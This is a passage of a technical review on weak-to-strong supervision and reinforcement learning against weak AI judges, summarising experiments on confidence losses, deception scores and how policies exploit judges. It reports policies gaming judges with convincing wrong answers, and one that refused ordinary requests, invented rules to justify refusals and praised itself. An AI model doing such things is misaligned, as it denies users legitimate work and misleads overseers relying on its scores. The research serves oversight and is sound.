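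A student may also represent the right answer internally more accurately than its outputs suggest. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the base model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to predict from the activations, although the student's own answers were less than 78% accurate. Extracting the better answers this way requires correct labels, so the method can detect the gap between the student's activations and its outputs but can't fix it when only weak labels are available.

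### Overfitting within a single pass

With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its teacher, and PGR would be zero. Real students stop far short of that, but Burns and colleagues saw them move towards it. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. As in the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the decline came too early to be caused by memorising examples, so the student was learning a general pattern in the teacher's errors.

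Stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaks would avoid some of this loss. Doing so typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling, and by 15 points on the language tasks compared with training to the end.

This kind of early stopping is not available in practice, because a developer who relies on a weak teacher has no true labels with which to find the peak. Burns and colleagues call it cheating. The developer can instead stop when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks, but on the language tasks this left PGR 10 points below what stopping on true labels achieved. Held-out weak labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so a student that is learning those errors appears to be improving.

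*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bounds on the student's error depend on the teacher's accuracy and on how well the teacher's stated probabilities match that accuracy. The paper advises against training too long on weak labels but doesn't specify when to stop. Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, dropout and updating only a small number of parameters, and found no significant improvement.

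### The auxiliary confidence loss

The most successful remedy on the language tasks lets the student disagree with its teacher. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The threshold varies so that half the examples in each batch round to 1, because the datasets contain equal numbers of both answers. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

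The formula is equivalent to training on a mixture of the two labels:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.3, and the rounding threshold is 0.5. The student's probability rounds to 0, so with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175. Ordinary training would have pushed the student towards yes, but this target makes it more confident in no. Once α exceeds 0.5, even a certain teacher can't move the target across 0.5. The teacher therefore influences the student most early in training, before α has risen.

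With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes and overfit less. When the gap between teacher and student was large, it cut the advantage of early stopping on true labels rather than weak ones from about 15 points to about 5.

The method depends on the student being right when it disagrees with the teacher, because the added term reinforces a confident mistake as strongly as a correct answer. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, which have less knowledge. It barely helped when the prompt stated the teacher's verdict, where average PGR was 0.046. Setting the threshold also requires knowing the balance between the possible answers, which makes the method hard to apply to open-ended text.

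### Can a 125-million-parameter teacher match human labels?

Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a student predicts preferences. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained policies on weak labels, measured the quality of their responses, and got much more favourable results.

They split Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data into two halves and used the human labels in one half to train the teacher, OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, by DPO. They then used the teacher to label the other half, marking as preferred the response whose log-probability had risen more relative to the teacher's reference model. They trained larger students by DPO on these weak labels and compared them with students trained on the human labels for the same pairs. The gold standard was a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model.

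The table shows the results for a student with 1.3 billion parameters, whose average gold score before any fine-tuning was about 2.2.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| Weak teacher, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Weak teacher, only pairs where it agreed with humans | 100% | 4.78 |
| Weak teacher, only pairs where it disagreed with humans | 0% | 4.01 |
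| Human, with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Human, only the randomly reversed pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

The weak teacher disagreed with human labels on nearly 40% of pairs, yet a student trained on its labels did at least as well by this measure as one trained on human labels. Training only on the pairs where they disagreed, using the teacher's labels, still improved the student considerably. Randomly flipping the same share of human labels did much more harm, so the teacher's disagreements can't have been random noise.

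Many of the disagreements between the teacher and people were close calls. When the two agreed, the preferred response scored 2.27 higher than the rejected one on average. When they disagreed, the human choice scored only 0.36 higher, and the gold model ranked the teacher's choice first 44.3% of the time. Judged by the gold model, people therefore led the teacher by only 11.4 percentage points on the disagreements, which is about 4.5% of all pairs. The 60.6% agreement rate makes the weak labels look much worse than this gap does.

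This also explains why random errors did more damage here than the teacher's errors, although Burns and colleagues had found random errors relatively harmless. Random reversals affect obvious cases as often as close ones, and reversing an obvious case teaches the student to prefer a much worse response. The harm from wrong labels depends on how much worse the wrongly preferred responses are, as well as on whether the student can predict the errors.

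The evidence that weak labels are better than human ones is thin. Over five random divisions of the data, the average gold scores were 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference between the averages is well within that spread. With Mistral-7B as the student, the gap in gold score was larger, at 7.90 for weak labels against 7.19 for human labels. But when GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the students trained on weak labels, including the Mistral student, won about half the time. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result supports rough equality but can't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

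The gold model may also share some of the teacher's preferences. In two of the disagreements that Tao and Li print, the human annotator preferred a reply that asked the user for clarification, while the small teacher and the gold model both scored a direct answer higher. When a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the gold model gave 6.82 to a list of vegetables and 3.25 to a reply asking whether the user meant nutrients. Two other reward models also favoured the students trained on the weak teacher's feedback overall, but they could share the same preference for direct answers.

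Tao and Li attribute the contrast with Burns and colleagues partly to noisy human preferences, which make accuracy on human-labelled pairs a questionable measure. But random noise in the test labels can't by itself explain a low PGR. Suppose the teacher, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 62% and 80%, and a random quarter of the test labels are wrong. The measured accuracies would be 55%, 56% and 65%, and PGR is 0.1 whether it is calculated from the true or the measured accuracies. Systematic quirks in the human labels could help explain a low PGR, because a ceiling model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' habits and score higher on the test without judging quality any better.

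The size of the teacher also made little difference in Tao and Li's experiments. Teachers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters produced students of nearly the same quality. GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on this dataset, sometimes produced worse labels than the smallest teacher. The three trained teachers had learned from the same human labels, and noise in those labels may have limited them equally.

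### Copying a weak model's changes

A teacher can pass on more than the order of two responses. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train a strong model to reproduce the change that preference training made in a weak one. For each response in the data, the method minimises:

(1 / length) × (γ × strong model's gain − weak model's gain)²

Gain has the same meaning as in DPO, and each model is compared with its own reference model. The weak model's gain is fixed because its preference training is complete. The method needs only single responses, without rejected alternatives.

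If the strong model could match the target exactly, each response's probability would be proportional to:

strong reference probability × (weak probability after training / weak probability before)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, the exponent is above 1 and the strong model amplifies the weak model's change. Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.1 in their dialogue experiment, which gives an exponent of 10.

They report that the preferences transferred and often became stronger. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was used to train a 7-billion-parameter one on HH-RLHF dialogue, the method won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini than applying DPO directly to the larger model. It also raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 39.7% to 49.6%.

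The same exponent would amplify a teacher's faults. Suppose preference training multiplied the weak model's odds of choosing a padded answer over a concise one by 1.5. With an exponent of 10, the strong model's target multiplies those odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. The objective uses only the size of the weak model's change, so it amplifies faults and improvements alike.

Zhu and colleagues trained a weak model to write summaries within a fixed range of lengths, with no reward for quality, and then transferred the change to a strong model. The strong model kept to the range about as well as one trained directly on the length reward. The transfer is indiscriminate, so a preference for length that came from a judge's error should transfer just as easily.

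Unfamiliar prompts are another risk, because this method and Tao and Li's both use a model's gains in log-probability as scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested such scores after training on summaries of Reddit posts and found them less accurate than an ordinary reward model on summaries of news articles. They were also less accurate when the responses came from different models. A weak teacher's change is therefore least reliable on prompts and responses unlike its training data. A small γ enlarges the change on those prompts and responses too.

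### Errors where the teacher lacks knowledge

Even when a student's average accuracy improves, the average doesn't show which questions it still gets wrong. This matters because a teacher can detect errors on questions within its knowledge but not on questions outside it. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a student's errors fall outside the teacher's knowledge when training also rewards something that conflicts with the teacher's labels.

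The teacher's labels were meant to make the student prefer harmless responses. Yang and colleagues introduced a conflict with this goal in two ways. In the explicit version, whenever the student favoured the harmful response, an extra term in the loss strengthened that preference. In the implicit version, they added 4,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness, in which the more helpful response was sometimes the more harmful one. They compared each student with a reference student trained on the same weak labels without the conflict.

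To define what a model knows, they trained the teacher's and student's base models on true labels. A model counts as knowing a pair if it then gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.75. Their measure, which they call the deception score, is:

deception score = lost pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all lost pairs

A lost pair is one that the reference student gets right and the student with the conflicting objective gets wrong. If the conflict causes 200 lost pairs, and 80 of them are pairs that only the strong model knows, the score is 80/200, or 0.4.

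In the reward-model experiments, teachers and students ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B. The scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the student became stronger or the teacher weaker. Yang and colleagues found the same trend when they trained policies on preference pairs, where the student received only the teacher's choices, not its probabilities.

Part of the trend is automatic, because a larger capability gap leaves more pairs known only to the strong model. If such pairs made up 30% of the test set and losses were spread at random across it, the score would be 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that, with the largest GPT-2 as the teacher, the score grew faster than the share of such pairs, especially under explicit conflict. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

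The measurements show where the errors fall, but they don't establish an intention to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's labels are weakest where it lacks knowledge. If the teacher gives the harmless response a probability of only 0.55, a small push from another objective is enough to reverse the student's preference, even if the student has no representation of what its teacher knows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels could also explain the pattern in their results without a conflicting objective. Under either explanation, the teacher can't detect the errors, so the practical problem remains.

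Yang and colleagues tried keeping only the labels that were correct and that the teacher was confident about, but this didn't reduce the score. This is what we would expect under the simpler explanation, since the filter removes the pairs the teacher is unsure about and leaves nothing to oppose the conflicting objective on those pairs. When the weak model instead taught a medium-sized model, which then taught Mistral-7B, the scores were consistently lower than when the weak model taught Mistral directly, though the improvement was only partial. Burns and colleagues had also found that using an intermediate model helped with chess, but in preliminary experiments it didn't help with reward modelling.

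### Success on one dataset and failure on another

Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on the same kind of data it trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also tested reward models on preference datasets the models had never seen. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher on half of the pairs, treating the dataset's own labels as true. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from these weak labels. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category. They used both Llama and Qwen models and averaged the results over three runs.

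The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset about helpfulness. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (1 billion parameters) | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
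| Strong model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student with ordinary training beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, where a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels scored 72.6%. Even on the dataset it had trained on, the student with ordinary training was less accurate than its teacher in 3 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model family.

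The confidence loss reversed the pattern in this case, making the student worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but much better on the unfamiliar datasets. It had no consistent advantage elsewhere. A Qwen student trained with this loss on the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness dataset beat its teacher on that dataset but did slightly worse than the teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Early stopping based on held-out HelpSteer3 data helped the Llama student on all three datasets, and its lead over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful rose from 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

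Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces generally useful features from pretraining with features specific to one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. ANCHOR had the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with ordinary training, the confidence loss and another method. In a small test of choosing the best of four responses, reward models trained with ANCHOR were correct 2.2 percentage points more often than those trained the ordinary way.

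Weak labels account for only a small part of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar data. With ordinary training, students were on average 6.37 points less accurate on an unfamiliar dataset than a strong model trained on that dataset's true labels. A strong model trained on true labels from the original dataset was already 5.22 points behind, so the weak labels added only 1.15. On familiar data, they lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 1.01 points. ANCHOR reduced the loss from weak labels on unfamiliar data to 0.23 points but could do little about the other 5.22.

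The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so the experiment can't show which difference causes the failures. In the hardest case, Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the student trained with ANCHOR scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%. The strong model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels scored 58.4%, so even correct labels were not enough for it to beat the weak teacher in this case.

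## What happens in reinforcement learning against a weak judge, and what sets the pace?

In reinforcement learning, a judge's errors can compound. When the policy produces a response that the judge wrongly accepts, training makes similar responses more common, and the judge wrongly rewards those too. Experiments published in 2026 measured how quickly this happens, how far it goes and which of a judge's errors the policy exploits first.

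A more accurate judge usually slows and limits exploitation. But accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts how much exploitation will occur, because that also depends on which wrong responses the policy already tends to write.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that give a score immediately with reasoning judges, which write out an analysis first. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a stronger model's scores as the truth. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9.

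Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 unseen prompts.

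Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely exploiting it. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. With a larger judge, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

A KL penalty didn't prevent exploitation either. Liu and colleagues repeated the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against their largest non-reasoning judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight. They tested only one judge and one policy, and a heavier penalty might have prevented the exploitation, though it would also have left less room for improvement.

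The largest non-reasoning judge also received a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge. The rubric raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policies still exploited the weaker judge.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters produced the opposite result. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. An accuracy test would not have predicted this difference, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less (85.9) than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (87.8). Gold scores still declined under the smallest reasoning judge, though less severely than under a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

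### When the gold judge makes the same mistakes

The high gold scores came from another form of exploitation. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and added text praising its own response. For example, it refused to write a short essay about good habits. The gold judge gave such refusals high scores, although it was already instructed to mark down text written to win a high score. Rewriting the judge's instructions several times didn't solve the problem.

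The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses different prompts and has a different judge, GPT-4.1, compare pairs of responses. On creative writing, it scored 89.6%, where the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores 50%, and it ranked above the much more capable Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts by similar means.

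Two further experiments suggest why the gold judge didn't detect the problem. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, such a judge agreed with the gold judge almost as often as before (85.1 against 85.9), but the gold scores of policies trained against it fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges. In the second, judges trained on shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with lower gold scores.

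One explanation is that a small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also acquires its weaknesses. A policy that exploits the small judge then exploits the gold judge too, so its gold score rises. If the small judge has different weaknesses, the policy learns exploits that the gold judge can detect, and its gold score falls. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, the reasoning judges may not have produced more useful policies.

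A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of quality only if the gold standard doesn't share the weak judge's errors. In this experiment, the gold judge labelled the training data, supplied the reasoning that the small judges copied, and evaluated the result. The researchers discovered the exploitation by reading the responses, not from the scores.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a more independent evaluation, with a panel of three leading models from different companies. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference than the judge, but not as the truth. Its main measure looks at the rubric criteria that the judge has newly credited since the last checkpoint, and counts a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge for medical questions, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% during training.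 With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even this panel could detect only errors in applying the rubric. On 78.4% of prompts, strong judges comparing whole responses without the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges. Training had made the responses more complete, as the rubric demanded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

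### Answers that become more convincing but not more correct

The known answer to a mathematics problem is a gold standard because it stays the same however persuasive a response is. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used this check on GSM8K to study a model that learns from its own judgements. Zhou trained the model with two rounds of DPO rather than continuous reinforcement learning, but the judge still scored new answers in each round.

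The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each question. The same model judged them without seeing the correct answer, and DPO trained the policy to prefer answers the judge had accepted to ones it had rejected. Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy at about 20% and left many wrong answers to exploit. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

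Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the policy's accuracy. Here the gap reached 74 points out of a possible 80. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, it can't exceed 5 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of the policy's ability, where most of its answers are wrong.

Zhou also trained the policy with the correct answers as the reward, and accuracy still didn't improve. The judge therefore didn't cause the lack of progress in this short training run, but it did cause more wrong answers to be accepted over time.

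The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. A larger Qwen3 judge, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77% of them. After training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, and every judge had previously rejected 117 of these. A judge from another company is therefore only partly independent.

This outcome is common but doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy, acceptance rose clearly in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

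The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. On a sample of 128 problems, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge that accepted 71.9% had also been told to solve the problem independently, so the instruction alone had little effect. When Zhou used a stricter version of the remedy as the training reward, with the policy's answer hidden from the judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

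But the remedy depends on a judge that can do the task. This one solved 93% of the problems when it was allowed to reason, so it was hardly weak at school mathematics. On programming problems, Zhou picked the judge's favourite of 16 attempts and measured how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Having the judge write its own solution first reduced the excess from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion. The remedy also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice.

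### Is it the judge's accuracy or the gap between judge and policy?

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly a policy exploits its judge. One view is that it depends on the gap in capability between them, so exploitation should be faster the more capable the policy is relative to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The other view is that the judge's own accuracy matters most, whatever policy it is judging.

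Weakening a judge reduces its accuracy and also shifts the capability gap in the policy's favour, so comparing two judges with the same policy can't show which of these sets the pace of judge hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) therefore varied both models. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smaller policy was trained against seven of the judges and the larger one against five, giving 12 combinations. Wang ran each combination two to four times, using GRPO with no KL penalty.

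The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was right. Wang measured the judge's initial accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

The depth of exploitation is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest increase possible:

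depth = (share accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers at the start and 70% later, the depth is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Wang defined the final depth as the average over steps 101 to 150. In the table below, exploitation begins when the depth is at least 0.3 for two consecutive measurements. Accuracy is the share of 200 unseen problems that the policy gets right when it always chooses the most probable next token.

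| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Step at which exploitation begins | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% | 17 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% | 17 | 0.85 |
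| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% | 23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% | 45 | 0.41 |

The judge accepted more answers by the end of training in every combination where Wang recorded acceptance, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. In the worst case, the policy got 2% of problems right and the judge accepted essentially all its answers. No combination gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy at any stage, which is about the sampling error. The policies did not show the early improvement that Gao and colleagues observed, so this was judge exploitation but not over-optimisation.

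Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted looked like ordinary work. Wang examined 220 of them and found a wrong setup in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one, every step was correct until the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. In nearly every combination, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

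These errors convinced other judges less often than Zhou's did. When Wang showed them to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters, the errors that had convinced the smallest Qwen2.5 judge rarely convinced it, while those that had convinced the larger Qwen2.5 judges sometimes did.

### Would the policies have learned from a perfect judge?

Accuracy might have stayed flat because the policies were too small or the training too short. Wang checked this by repeating the training with rewards based on the correct answers, then testing the policies on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, but its interval ran from −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have improved.

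The judges therefore kept the larger policy from improving. They may not be why the smaller policy failed to improve, because even rewarding correct answers had no clear benefit for it in 150 steps. But its accuracy stayed close to 33% with that reward, so the judges did cause its declines.

A developer who looked only at the answers sampled during training could easily overestimate how much the policies had learned. During training, the policy draws each token at random according to its probability, which produces more varied and less accurate answers than choosing the most probable token. The accuracy of these sampled answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang tested four of them at step 50 and found that the policies were mostly just making their usual answers more probable. For example, under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose by 23 points,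 but its accuracy when choosing the most probable token rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

### Why 12 combinations can't settle the question

Wang planned two comparisons before running most of the experiment. In one, the smaller policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller policy faced the larger gap, measured by either parameters or task performance. If the gap determined the pace, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one to exploit its judge. It took 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger policy, and reached a depth of 0.82, compared with 0.41. The other planned comparison came out the same way.

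The policies in these comparisons also differed, but changing the policy had much less effect than changing the judge. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, exploitation began at step 49 with the smaller policy and step 45 with the larger one.

Across all 12 combinations, the judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the final depth (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so more accurate judges were generally exploited less. The gap had a weaker correlation with depth, at −0.30, and its interval includes zero. Neither the AUC nor the gap clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation.

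The gap and the judge's accuracy, measured by AUC, are almost the same by construction, so this result does not clearly favour accuracy. Wang calculates the gap by converting the judge's AUC and the policy's initial accuracy to log-odds and subtracting the second from the first. With only two policies, the subtracted term takes only two values, so the gap and the AUC rank the seven judges of the smaller policy in the same order, and likewise the five judges of the larger policy. Only comparisons between the two policies can show which measure is more closely related to depth, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 12 combinations as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

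The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for supervising advanced systems. The only judge smaller than its policy was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). Exploitation began about as early as it did under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so neither could do much worse than the other.

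The earlier evidence on policy size is also mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports similar results across policy sizes, which suggests that the judge matters more. Raychev and colleagues' larger policy peaked earlier, which fits the gap account. Both results could hold if policy size matters only beyond some threshold, which a test with two or three sizes could easily miss.

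AUC predicts exploitation imperfectly. Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less, but judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families had exploitation depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. The small Qwen3 judge had almost the same AUC as a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge (0.702 against 0.697), yet the same policy exploited it sooner and more deeply. AUC averages over all the policy's initial answers, so it doesn't show which wrong answers the judge accepts or how easily the policy can produce more of them.

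### Predicting which error the policy exploits first

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes writes a response of the relevant kind and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

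This is the expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern receives per step at the start of training. The table gives three invented patterns for a run with 256 responses per step, the number Lyu and colleagues used.

| Pattern | Share of responses | Share the judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 90% | 0.9 |
| B | 3% | 50% | 3.8 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 1.3 |

Measured by exposure, B is the greatest danger, earning about four times as many rewards as A and three times as many as C. A would rank first if we tested only the judge, and C would rank first if we only counted the policy's responses.

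The experiments used mathematics problems and gave the judges the correct answer, so a judge only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Six of the seven judges were between 93% and 99% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers. They could still accept some responses that contained no solution, such as a claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often each judge accepted each one.

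The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so their combined exposure was below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. The researchers therefore added them to a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and the shares rotated between three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. The rotation separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how often the judge accepted it.

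Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in 6, and the one the policy produced most often spread first in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern to spread was neither the one accepted most often nor the one produced most often, like pattern B in the invented example. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs.

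Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. The researchers' fitted formula gives about 70 steps for pattern B and about 34 for a pattern with twice its exposure. This is to be expected if a pattern must collect a certain number of rewards before it spreads. In the main runs, that number of rewards ranged from 234 to 804.

The 12 successes are less independent than they appear, because the runs began from only three starting policies and the added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six new starting policies, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs. In another four runs, they added a rule that blocked one pattern, as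 a developer might when fixing a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would spread first in three of these runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in none.

Exposure helps explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Earlier researchers had made one of the judges by fine-tuning another to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one of the empty patterns 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

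### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues divided the problems by how often the policy could already solve them. It had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. Across 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, exploitation occurred on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems.

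This happens because GRPO computes each response's advantage relative to the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the judge accepts one response in a group of eight. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the accepted response has an advantage of +2.65. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of only +0.58. An exploit on a hard prompt is often the only accepted response in its group, so training reinforces it more strongly than an exploit on an easy prompt, where the judge also accepts several correct answers. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

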